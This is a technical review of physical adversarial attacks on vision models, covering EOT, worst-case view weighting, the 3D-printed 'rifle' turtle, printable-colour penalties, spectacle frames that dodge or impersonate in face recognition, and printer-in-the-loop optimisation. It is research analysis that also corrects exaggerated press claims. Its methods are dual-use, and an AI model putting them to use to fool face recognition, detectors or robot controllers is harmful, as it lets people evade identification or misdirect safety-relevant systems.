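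The type of transformation mattered even more. Patches optimised only over geometric changes, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, did nearly as well across viewing angles as patches optimised over all the transformations. Those optimised only over blur, noise and compression had a success rate close to zero in most views. Kurakin and colleagues had found that these same disturbances destroy most iterative adversarial images, so an attack has to withstand them, but it also has to work from different angles.

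### When the simulated views are wrong

A wide $T$ helps only if its transformations resemble what a camera records. A common shortcut is to warp a flat picture of the patch and paste it onto a photograph. To test this shortcut, Yuan and Zhang printed patches, fixed them to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each. They compared the success rate in these photographs with the rate predicted from pasted images.

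From less than a metre away and at angles of 45 degrees or more, pasting predicted that the attack would succeed 59.85% of the time, but in the real photographs it succeeded 0.19% of the time. Yuan and Zhang attribute the gap to the pasted patch still appearing to face the camera, when a real one would look narrow and distorted. Pasting doesn't always overestimate the attack's success, though. From one to three metres at the same steep angles, it predicted a success rate of 55.60%, and the rate in the photographs was 66.89%. With only seven objects, some of this variation may come from which objects were photographed at which distances.

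Over all the photographs, the two rates were much closer, at 51.72% and 45.26%, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Yuan and Zhang used pasting to evaluate finished patches, but attackers often use similar warps as $T$ during optimisation, and may then fit part of the perturbation to views that no real camera would produce.

### Real photographs instead of simulated ones

An attacker can avoid bad simulations by optimising over real photographs, as in two attacks that Athalye and colleagues describe. Sharif and colleagues (2016) collected a set of portraits and looked for one adversarial pattern for spectacle frames that would work across all of them. Evtimov and colleagues (2017) did much the same for road signs, using photographs they took themselves.

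Real photographs include realistic light, shadows and lens effects, so nobody has to model them. But a fixed set of photographs covers a limited number of views, and the optimisation can overfit to them, as it did with the five zoom levels. Taking and preparing enough photographs for each new object also takes a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues add that the method doesn't extend easily to 3D objects. A program can work out where each printed dot on a flat sign will appear in a photograph, but the texture of a solid object has no such simple mapping to a picture of it.

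Photographs of an unaltered sign also don't show how a printer will change the perturbation's colours, because the attacker adds the perturbation on a computer. Sharif and colleagues dealt with this separately, using a map of the colours their printer could reproduce. EOT can instead treat colour errors as one more random transformation, which also works when the errors vary from one print to the next.

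### The average view and the worst view

A high average can hide views in which the attack always fails. In the toy example, suppose the camera is in position 1 nine times out of ten. The average rise in the target's score is then

$$0.9(3a-2b)+0.1(-2a+3b)=2.5a-1.5b$$

The attacker increases this average by raising $a$ and lowering $b$, which backfires in view 2. Changes of just over 0.16 are enough for this attack to succeed in 90% of draws, whereas fooling both views would take changes of 0.8. Accepting failure in view 2 may make sense for an attacker who needs a wrong label in most frames of a video, but not for one who needs it in every frame.

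The alternative is to optimise for the worst view. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, put averaging and worst-case optimisation into one formula. They divide the transformations into $K$ kinds and give each kind a weight $w_i$. With $F_i(\delta)$ for the attack's average loss on kind $i$, which is high when the attack is failing, they solve

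$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_iF_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\lVert w-\frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The program alternates between improving the perturbation $\delta$ and shifting weight towards the kinds of transformation on which the attack is doing worst. The last term pulls the weights back towards equality. If $\gamma$ is very large, every weight stays at $1/K$, which is the ordinary average used in EOT. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the single worst kind. Wang and colleagues avoid that extreme because it makes the optimisation unstable, as the weight jumps from one kind to another.

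They tested both approaches on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using untargeted attacks on four networks. Each altered picture came in six versions: as it was, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, with changed brightness, with changed gamma (a non-linear brightness setting), and cropped. With equal weights, the attack fooled the networks on 85% to 91% of all versions, but it fooled them on all six versions of the same picture only 56% to 72% of the time, depending on the network.

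Adjusting the weights raised the second range to between 60% and 77%. The average gain was 5.7 percentage points, a relative improvement of 9.39% according to Wang and colleagues. On one network, accuracy on horizontally flipped pictures fell from 21.9% to 14.8%, while accuracy on unflipped ones rose only from 7.7% to 8.5%. The average success rate also rose slightly on all four networks. This is possible because, with equal weights, some of the optimisation goes into lowering the loss on versions that already fool the network, which doesn't raise the success rate.

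Wang and colleagues worked with a short list of transformations, but rotations form a continuous range, so the ones that weaken the attack must first be found. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called maxima over transformation (MaxOT). At each stage, MaxOT searches for the rotations and other changes that weaken the current attack most, then improves the attack against them. The search follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the rotation angles and uses the results of earlier searches to choose promising starting points. It keeps several of these transformations at a time because the loss has many separate peaks, and improving the attack against one can leave the others unchanged.

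Their classifiers identify objects from point clouds, sets of 3D positions measured on a surface, so the attack alters shape instead of colour. Under rotation, switching from EOT to MaxOT raised targeted success from 76.2% to 82.5% on one classifier, from 74.3% to 84.1% on a second and from 65.7% to 72.4% on a third. Miao and colleagues also 3D-printed and scanned 50 objects made by each method, and the success rate was 72.36% for EOT and 80.12% for MaxOT. That gap is equivalent to about four objects in fifty, so the printed test would be weak evidence without the larger digital one.

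### A patch for any scene

The "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues applies EOT to the surroundings as well as the view, so the scene becomes another thing to draw at random:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T,\,l\sim L}\big[\log P(y_t\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ is a photograph from a training set $X$, $t$ is a rotation or change of size, and $l$ is a position in the photograph. The function $A$ applies $t$ to the patch and pastes it over the photograph at $l$. Each optimisation step uses new photographs and placements, so a pattern that depends on a particular background gains little on average.

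The formula has no distance term, but Brown and colleagues also made disguised versions by limiting the distance from a starting image. One looked like a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign and kept much of its effect.

Brown and colleagues optimised one patch against five ImageNet classifiers together, averaging over models as well as scenes. They tested the patch at several sizes, pasting each size at random positions into 400 test photographs. Larger patches worked better. A patch needs far more area to work in any scene than a perturbation needs to work on one known picture. They contrast the patch with an earlier untargeted attack that fooled a classifier on most of a set of 32-by-32-pixel images by changing a single pixel in each.

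There is less evidence for the printed sticker. Brown and colleagues show the photographs of the banana and a video, and they advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. The sticker had some effect in a phone app that they had not designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not optimised the colours for printing. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) lists a 93% success rate for the printed patch at one metre, but Brown and colleagues' paper contains no such figure.

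### Recent changes to the sampling

Plain EOT is still in use nine years after its introduction. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses it to make patches against models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. Each update averages the gradients from eight draws, each of which places a 50-by-50-pixel patch at random in an image 224 pixels wide.

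Some newer attacks extend $T$ to things the attacker doesn't make. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a patch whose effect depends on what is next to it. The optimisation moves, rotates, resizes and relights the neighbouring object, and varies the background. Because the patch has to respond to one feature of its surroundings and ignore the rest, the background needs more careful sampling than it does for an ordinary patch, which should work in any surroundings.

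Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, changed the order in which views were sampled. They optimised a bottle's texture to attract a simulated robot arm that had a camera on its wrist and started 25 to 80 centimetres away. From far away the camera picks up only the coarse pattern, while fine detail matters close up, so optimising for all distances at once can call for conflicting changes to the texture. Lee and colleagues therefore began with mostly distant views and moved gradually to near ones, so that fine detail was added to a coarse pattern that already worked.

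The arm went to the bottle in 80.36% of trials with this schedule, 73.72% with uniform sampling and 67.04% with the schedule reversed. In the reversed version, optimising for distant views last blurred the fine detail that the program had already found. The order would matter much less if the optimisation always reached the best texture for a given mix of views, so the 13-point gap between the original and reversed schedules suggests that EOT often stops well short of that texture.

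Lee and colleagues also let the distribution of views change with the texture. A texture that attracts the robot's arm brings the camera closer, which changes what the camera records next. At each stage, they ran the robot for ten steps with the current texture and optimised over the resulting views. A fixed $T$ would have included views the arm no longer reached and missed some of the views it did reach.

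MohajerAnsari and colleagues object to how attackers report EOT results, because progress averaged over transformations can differ from success in the plain, untransformed view. They therefore measure the plain view separately. Their attack tries to stop a detector from finding an object, and it counts as a success only if the detector's confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. Adding EOT changed plain-view success from 77.5% to 79.3% on one detector, from 89.7% to 87.6% on another and from 59.1% to 60.2% on a third. The attack has no access to gradients and estimates them by querying the detector, so extra views require more queries. On the first detector, the median number of queries rose from 1,079 to 1,582. These figures suggest that EOT did little harm in the plain view, but they don't measure how much more robust the additional queries made the attack.

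## The 3D-printed turtle and baseball

In the July 2017 version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues dealt only with flat pictures. In the October 2017 version, they added solid objects, replaced the cap on pixel changes with the LAB penalty, and began counting how the classifier labelled their photographs. In the June 2018 version, they repeated the simulations with more solid objects.

Andrew Ilyas, then an undergraduate, and three friends doubted the claim that seeing objects from many viewpoints would protect a car from adversarial attacks, so they planned an experiment with 3D-printed turtles to disprove it, according to MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*

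### Rendering as a matrix multiplication

To optimize a texture with gradients, a program has to know how changing the texture would change each pixel of the image the classifier receives. An ordinary 3D renderer doesn't provide this, and differentiating through its handling of rotation, perspective and occlusion is awkward.

Athalye and colleagues found that they could fool the classifier by changing only the object's colours. Because the geometry stays the same, the pose determines which texture pixels appear at each point on the screen, and in what proportions.

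Suppose a screen pixel shows a point on the turtle's shell that lies between four texture pixels, with $a$ and $b$ above and $c$ and $d$ below. If the point is a quarter of the way across and halfway down, standard interpolation gives the screen pixel the value

$$0.375a+0.125b+0.375c+0.125d$$

Every other texture pixel has a weight of zero. A screen pixel that shows the background has a weight of zero for the whole texture and takes a constant colour instead. If $x$ is the list of all texture values, $M$ the table of weights with one row for each screen pixel, and $b$ now the list of background colours, the whole image is

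$$r=Mx+b$$

$M$ is enormous, but almost all its entries are zero, so it takes little memory to store and little computation to multiply. An existing renderer already computes which part of the texture belongs at each screen pixel, so the program can get $M$ from it without differentiating the renderer.

The derivative of $Mx+b$ with respect to $x$ is just $M$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \log P(y_t\mid Mx+b)=M^{\top}\,\nabla_r \log P(y_t\mid r)$$

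The backward pass through the classifier gives a gradient for each screen pixel, and multiplying by $M^{\top}$ carries these gradients back to the texture using the same weights. If the gradient for "rifle" is 2 at the screen pixel above, that pixel contributes 0.75 to each of the gradients of texture pixels $a$ and $c$, and 0.25 to each of the other two. If a texture pixel affects several screen pixels, their contributions are added. The far side of the turtle is hidden in this view, so its texture pixels get a gradient only from poses in which they are visible.

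Each new pose needs a new $M$ and $b$. At every step, the program averages over a batch of 40 views, as EOT requires, but it may reuse up to 80% of the previous batch. This saves a lot of rendering while still changing the set of views. At least eight views are new each time, and even with maximum reuse a view lasts only about five steps on average. The attack on five exact zoom levels failed because its set of views was fixed.

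The method works only because the colours enter the image linearly. If the attacker also changed the turtle's shape, $M$ itself would change, and the program would need derivatives of the geometry. Light bouncing from one part of the object to another would also break the formula, since the colour of one patch would then be multiplied by the colour of another.

### Two hundred simulated objects

For the June 2018 version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues took ten 3D models and chose 20 target labels at random for each. They optimised a texture for every pairing, which gave 200 adversarial objects, and rendered each object in 100 random poses. The object could be slightly off centre and turned in any direction, 2.5 to 3.0 units from the simulated camera, against a plain background of any colour from dark grey to white.

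Inception v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across objects. Since the mean is only 16.6 points below 100%, a spread that wide implies that some objects did far worse than the rest. The random choice of 100 poses would account for only about four points of that spread. In the October version, with five models and 100 objects, the mean was almost the same at 84.0%, but at least one object never got its target label.

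A workshop version of the paper by Athalye and colleagues includes a sample of these objects, with the classifier's probabilities in four poses. The table lists these probabilities in order, as percentages.

| Object | Target label | Right label, before the attack | Target label, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Jigsaw puzzle | 97, 96, 96, 20 | 100, 99, 99, 83 |
| Turtle | Bouvier des Flandres (a dog) | 94, 98, 90, 97 | 1, 6, 21, 84 |
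| Barrel | Guillotine | 96, 99, 96, 97 | 10, 95, 91, 4 |
| Baseball | Green lizard | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 66, 94, 87, 94 |
| Baseball | Airedale (a dog) | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 94, 6, 96, 18 |
| Dog | Bittern (a bird) | 1, 32, 12, 0 | 97, 91, 98, 97 |
| Orange | Power drill | 73, 29, 20, 85 | 89, 75, 98, 84 |

The attack's success depends heavily on the target class. The same turtle was reliably classified as a jigsaw puzzle when textured for that target, but much less reliably as a Bouvier des Flandres when textured for that one. The Bouvier texture also had the largest perturbation of the seven, about 1.6 times that of the jigsaw texture. Presumably the Bouvier target was so hard to reach that even a larger perturbation didn't help much.

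The classifier, Inception v3, hardly recognised the dog even before the attack, and it had trouble with other objects too. Across all ten 3D models, it gave the right label in only 68.8% of views of the unaltered objects. Random rotation may partly explain this, because it produces views from underneath and upside down, which are rare in ordinary photographs.

This low baseline would matter a lot for an untargeted attack, since the classifier already mislabeled unaltered objects in nearly a third of views. It matters much less for the targeted attack's 83.4% success rate, because the classifier almost never gave an unaltered object the randomly chosen target label. The October version, which used five models, had a higher baseline of 84.0%. Going from five models to ten lowered accuracy on unaltered objects by 15 points and the attack's success rate by less than one point.

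### Adding the printer, the light and the camera

A printed turtle differs from a rendered one in ways that the simulation so far had ignored. The lighting changes, the camera adds noise, and the printer gets the colours wrong. Athalye and colleagues used a commercial full-colour 3D printing process whose colour errors varied from one print to the next. They kept the earlier ranges for distance, position, rotation and background, and added these random changes to the simulated views:

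| What varies | Range | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount added to overall brightness | −0.15 to 0.15 | Lighting |
| Factor multiplying overall brightness | 0.5 to 2.0 | Lighting |
| Amount added to each colour channel | −0.15 to 0.15 | Colour error |
| Factor multiplying each colour channel | 0.7 to 1.3 | Colour error |
| Standard deviation of random noise | 0 to 0.1 | Camera noise |

These changes are large on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the brightness turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into white, and multiplying red by 1.3 and blue by 0.7 turns the same grey into a light brown. A perturbation that depended on an exact shade would fail after such a change, so the optimisation has to find patterns that still fool the classifier when the colours are far from the intended ones.

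Athalye and colleagues call this a "crude, high-variance approximation" of rendering and photography. It omits shadows and shiny highlights, for instance, which change the brightness of only part of an object. They use wide ranges to make up for such omissions. This makes the pattern more visible, and they expect that a more accurate printer would have let them use a smaller perturbation. Someone who knew the intended setting well could also narrow the ranges, for example by measuring the lighting in one room.

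### A hundred photographs of each object

Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle and a baseball. They drew the target labels at random and got "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. For the turtle, they accepted any of ImageNet's five turtle labels as correct.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
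|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

They also printed unaltered copies, which the classifier labelled correctly in every photograph. Unlike in the simulation, there were no baseline errors, so nearly all the wrong labels must come from the altered textures. As an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts as a success, the turtle worked in 98 photographs and the baseball in 90.

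Many of the other wrong labels were similar to the target label. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle", which ImageNet lists separately from "rifle". The classifier often labelled the baseball as coffee or a bakery.

A likely reason is that the classifier's last layer tends to use similar weights for labels of similar things. It computes each label's score as a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the image, so a texture that produces the features of a rifle also raises the score for "revolver". The optimisation has to make "rifle" score higher than similar labels as well as higher than "turtle". A slight change in angle or colour can reverse the small difference in score between two kinds of gun while leaving the large difference between a gun and a turtle intact.

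How much the near misses matter depends on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to trigger a system that raises an alarm for any firearm, "revolver" and "assault rifle" work as well as "rifle", so the 82% success rate understates the attack's success. Athalye and colleagues rank these labels but don't give a count for each, so the rate for any firearm label is known only to lie between 82% and 98%. For an attacker who needs the label "espresso", a photograph labelled "bakery" is a failure.

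The baseball's lower score is harder to explain. In the simulated sample, the classifier recognised the unaltered baseball more confidently than any other object, with a probability of 100% in every view, so perhaps it is hard to disguise. But "espresso" may also be a harder target than "rifle", or the baseball may have printed less accurately. Each object had only one target and one altered print, so nobody can tell these explanations apart. A second copy of the same turtle could also have scored differently, given how much the printer's colours varied.

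### The claim that it worked from every angle

The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and identified it correctly in 2. It gave the baseball its target label in 59 of 100 photographs. These results contradict the popular account that the classifier labeled the turtle a rifle from every angle. Engadget's *MIT students trick an AI into classifying this turtle as a gun* (2017), for example, reported that such images fool an AI "regardless of the angle of the object".

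The exaggeration began with the researchers. In *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), labsix wrote that Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle". The announcement by their laboratory, MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, used "no matter what angle" for both objects. A figure caption in the October paper describes the turtle as perturbed "to classify as a rifle at every viewpoint". This could describe the optimisation's aim, but few readers would take it that way. The same paper includes the table with the 82% figure and all 100 photographs, each marked with the classifier's output.

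A video of the turtle may have helped spread the story. Athalye and colleagues ran every frame through the classifier and reported that the turtle was "consistently classified as a rifle". But neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so hundreds of frames along one camera path can cover fewer angles than 100 separate photographs.

News coverage got other details wrong too. Quartz's *There’s a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* put the success rate at more than 90% and described the model as "object detection AI". The paper's figure is 82%, and the model was a classifier. Vanian (2017), in *Why Google’s Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle*, wrote that the algorithm had "subtly modified a photo of a turtle", which leaves out the printed object.

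The word "subtly" is also doubtful. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, describe the turtle and baseball as having "visible perturbation patterns". They noticed the same thing in the flat cat pictures from July. The version that only had to work at different sizes had slightly blurred fur, which most people would miss, but the version that also had to survive rotation looked obviously tampered with. The turtle is still easy to recognise as a turtle, but it would not look identical to an unaltered one beside it.

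### How far the photographs generalise

In the simulation, a program drew the poses at random from a stated distribution, so the average describes that distribution. For the prints, Athalye and colleagues chose the viewpoints by hand, so the turtle's 82% does not estimate a rate for any well-defined larger set of views. If the 100 photographs had been a random sample, the turtle's true rate would probably lie between 73% and 88%, and the baseball's between 49% and 68%. Someone walking round a turtle on a table will take few photographs of its underside, for example, and it is impossible to tell whether that raised or lowered the score.

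Three years later, *Multiview-Robust 3D Adversarial Examples of Real-world Objects* (2020) tested viewpoints more systematically. It reports attacks on rendered objects that succeeded from every viewpoint on a regular grid of whole-number angles, after optimisation on as little as 1% of the possible views in some experiments. Researchers can therefore check a claim about "every viewpoint", at least on a computer. Photographing a real object by hand from tens of thousands of angles is impractical, but a turntable and a fixed camera would have given the turtle a repeatable set of views.

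Distance is a more serious limitation. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, so the object's apparent size varied by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with nearly 1.6 for the flat pictures in the same paper. Lu and colleagues accordingly say that the printed objects fool classifiers from different angles "at a roughly fixed distance". Fine patterns blur as a camera moves back, so success at one distance is weak evidence of success at another. The published rates don't separate the photographs by distance.

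The results did extend beyond the simulation in one respect. The optimisation used only plain backgrounds, but the classifier still labelled the turtle "rifle" in real surroundings with very different lighting. labsix photographed the turtle against an underwater background and the baseball in a baseball mitt. The classifier still gave the target labels, though these settings should have helped it, since rifles are rarely found underwater and espresso is rarely found in a mitt. The researchers chose these pictures because the attack succeeded, so the pictures can't be used to estimate a success rate, but they make it unlikely that the attack depended on an empty background.

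All these results come from white-box attacks on Inception v3. An attacker who doesn't know which model the camera uses can't run a white-box attack on it, and the 82% doesn't show how often the turtle would fool another classifier.

### "A practical concern"

In October 2017, Athalye and colleagues wrote that their work demonstrated "conclusively that adversarial examples are a concern in real-world systems". By June 2018 they had softened this to say that the results "suggest" that adversarial examples and objects are a practical concern. The results easily support the narrower claim that a classifier can give an object the same chosen wrong label from many viewpoints. One turtle would have been enough to show this, because the opposing view was that such an object was impossible when the viewpoint changed.

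The turtle also undermines the majority vote over recent frames that Lu, Sibai and colleagues had proposed for cars. Voting works if errors are rare, but the classifier usually mislabels an adversarial object. If each frame independently gave "rifle" with a probability of 82%, "rifle" would win a majority of five frames about 96% of the time. For the baseball, "espresso" would win about 67% of the time, and the correct label would almost never win. Real frames are not independent, so an angle at which the attack fails could last for several frames, but voting would still tend to strengthen the attack.

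The turtle and baseball are a practical concern only if further premises hold. One is that some system acts on the label of a classifier like Inception v3. Lu and colleagues deny this for road signs, because a system has to find the sign in a larger scene before it can label it. A classifier expects an image mostly filled by one object, so in their view an attack on a road-sign classifier poses "no particular threat". This objection does not apply when a person points a camera at one object and asks what it is, though a wrong answer tends to do the least harm in those cases.

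Another premise is that someone would find such an object useful. In its announcement, MIT CSAIL imagined a bomb that a classifier would label as a tomato, and even an object that the method could make "entirely invisible". The experiment included neither. Athalye and colleagues made harmless objects look like other things, using models of a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange and a turtle in the October version. They chose the targets at random, so there is no obvious reason why the method should fail on a weapon. Invisibility makes sense only for a detector, because a classifier always picks a label from its list. The main objections to the bomb scenario appear in the same announcement. The researchers knew of no evidence that anyone was using such objects, 3D printing was "tedious, complicated and expensive", and airport scanners use X-rays, so a pattern of surface colours would be a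 poor disguise.

Ilyas later defended the work differently, telling MIT News that research on adversarial examples is "about optimizing for the worst case instead of the average case". On this view, it is troubling that an altered stop sign could fool a car, even if no attacker ever makes one. That is a good reason to study the turtle, since no one could tell from the classifier's 78% accuracy on ordinary photographs that it could label a recoloured toy a "rifle" from most sides. But this concern is about how classifiers work, and it would stand even if every practical attack were too much trouble to carry out. Calling the attacks "practical" is a further claim about attackers and whole systems, which could not be tested with two toys and one classifier.

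## Printing, projection and photography: carrying the pattern into the world

Athalye and colleagues allowed for the faults of their printer and camera by simulating a wide range of random colour and lighting errors. Other researchers have measured such faults, included the real equipment in the optimisation, or avoided ink. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor and attacking the model. The attacker loses direct control of the pixel values during manufacture and capture.

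### What changes between the file and the photograph

A printer's gamut, the range of colours it can reproduce, covers only part of what an image file can specify. If a pattern alternates between red values of 0.85 and 0.95 but the printer can't go above 0.8, both values print as 0.8 and the pattern disappears. Glare has a similar effect where a glossy surface reflects a lamp into the lens, because the pixels there reach the sensor's maximum and the colours underneath are lost. The camera then applies noise reduction, colour correction and compression.

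Errors from printing and scanning can be much larger than the perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), a study of adversarial spectacle frames, changing a face's pixels by an average of 1.7 fooled a face-recognition network in every digital attempt. When the researchers printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 per pixel. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out, but errors that depend on the pattern, such as the loss of colours the printer can't reproduce, don't.

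Adversarial patches can lose much of their effect when printed, even on an expensive printer. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) made patches to hide five objects from two detectors and printed them on a machine that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with patches pasted in digitally, and 0.90 with printed patches.

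Biton and colleagues report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital patches and the photographed stickers. This figure overstates the distortion, since 78% of pixels also changed between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the changes is a better measure, and the largest change in any pixel averaged 221 brightness levels for the stickers, compared with 75 for the untouched scene.

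The attacker can calculate in advance how much detail distance will remove. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, do this for decals on vehicle roofs, seen from the air. If a decal is $s$ metres wide and has $R$ cells of colour across it, and each camera pixel covers $g$ metres, the number of cells per camera pixel along one side is

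$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

For a two-metre decal with 256 cells across, photographed at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, $\rho$ is about 7. The decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image, so single cells can't be resolved. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern to match this resolution during optimisation, so the attack doesn't rely on detail that the camera can't record.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

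Sharif and colleagues designed frames for two purposes. In dodging, the wearer avoids being recognised, and in impersonation the network identifies the wearer as a chosen other person. To make the frames survive printing, they added two penalties to the attack. One is the non-printability score, which for a pixel of colour $\hat p$ is

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}|\hat p-p|$$

where $P$ is a set of colours that the printer can produce. The score is zero if $\hat p$ matches any colour in $P$, and a pattern's score is the sum over its pixels. To find $P$, they printed a palette that sampled the RGB colour space at even intervals and photographed it. The photograph contained at least 10,000 distinct colours, which they reduced to 30 to save computation.

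Taken literally, the formula barely penalises some colours that the printer can't produce, because it multiplies the distances. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a pixel that is 0.6 away from all 30 printable colours scores $0.6^{30}$, or about 0.0000002, which is almost as good as a perfect match. An alternative is to penalise the distance to the nearest printable colour. Shrestha and colleagues use a smoothed version of this, in which the two nearest colours both affect the gradient.

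The other penalty is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

$$\mathrm{TV}(r)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(r_{i,j}-r_{i+1,j})^2+(r_{i,j}-r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the perturbation at position $(i,j)$. A checkerboard of single pixels alternating between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ adds about $2.8\epsilon$ per pixel to the penalty. If the squares are 20 pixels wide, the average drops to about $0.2\epsilon$, because only pixels at the edges of squares differ from their neighbours. The penalty therefore favours broad areas of similar colour, which survive blur and misalignment better.

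The full problem is

$$\min_r\ \sum_{x\in X}L(x+r,c_t)+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

where $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, $c_t$ is the person to impersonate and $L$ is the network's loss. Sharif and colleagues set $\kappa_1$ to 0.15 and $\kappa_2$ to 0.25. At each step they also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since glasses move on the face.

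Even a colour within a printer's range can come out wrong. Sharif and colleagues therefore recorded the colour that came out for each colour they requested, then requested whichever would print closest to the one they wanted. *TRAP* (2026), which describes patches against robot-control models, uses a newer version of this method, in which a small neural network learns the colour shift from a printed and photographed colour board. The optimisation then passes the patch through that network.

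Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents to print and were fixed to real glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, the smaller network accepts a match only if its confidence is above 0.85, and the larger one only if its confidence is above 0.90.

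| People the network knows | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was reliable, but impersonation worked either most of the time or hardly at all, and each wearer tried only one randomly chosen target per network. Frames of the usual size never let Wearer C dodge the smaller network, so he needed larger ones. He was the only person in that network's training photographs who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

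All these frames used both penalties, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), printed patches never raised a model's confidence in a false "stop sign" above 0.5. The paper attributes this to the non-printability score, arguing that fewer colours leave the attacker fewer options.

Shrestha and colleagues tested this in simulated aerial images. Their attacker has the gradients of one detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image, and can stick a decal on a flat part of a vehicle's roof. They optimised two kinds of decal with identical settings except for the palette. One palette was spaced evenly through RGB space, and the other came from printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. (They describe Sharif and colleagues' palette as a fixed reference set, although it too came from a photographed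 print.)

The printer's palette did better on three of six segmentation models with fixed lists of labels, by 12 percentage points on one. It did worse on a segmentation model that accepts text descriptions and on two of four detectors. All these rates are measured against a control patch of the same size. Palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and saturation but different hues had success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. So hue can matter a good deal, and a printable palette isn't necessarily worse.

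The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

A colour map can correct only errors that repeat. If the same requested colour value prints as 0.45 one day and 0.55 the next, no single correction works for both, so the attacker has to treat the error as random and use EOT, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle.

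An attacker can combine the two methods. Suppose a printer always dims red by 20%, with a further variation of 5% either way. The map can correct the 20%, and EOT then only has to cover factors from 0.95 to 1.05. The gamut still needs separate treatment, because simulated random brightening and dimming won't stop a pattern from relying on colours the printer can't produce.

### The printer and camera in the loop

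Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use a real printer and camera instead of a model of them. At each step of the attack, they print the picture, photograph it and give the photograph to the classifier. This measures the attack's real effect, but the program can't compute how each value in the file affects the photograph, so it can't get an exact gradient.

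Their solution is a straight-through estimator. Let $d$ stand for printing, photographing and cropping, and let $f$ be the classifier. They write the output as

$$f(d(x+\delta))=f\big((x+\delta)+C\big),\qquad C=d(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)$$

and treat $C$, the total error made by the equipment, as a constant when they compute the gradient. In effect, the program works out which way to push each pixel of the photograph, then pushes the same pixel of the file that way.

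This works as long as brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching pixel in the photograph. The amount of brightening doesn't matter, because the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Xu and colleagues call the sign "always accurate", which is too strong. If the cropping is off by a pixel, the program pairs each pixel of the file with the wrong pixel of the photograph, and they concede that their cropping was sometimes imperfect.

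Tests of the method used six ImageNet pictures, an office laser printer and a hand-held iPhone. The attack was untargeted and took 12 steps, each with a new printout. Before the attack, the classifier got five of the six pictures right, both as files and in photographs. The table shows how many it got right afterwards.

| Limit, in brightness levels | Ordinary attack, files | Ordinary attack, photographs | Equipment in the loop, files | Equipment in the loop, photographs |
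|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
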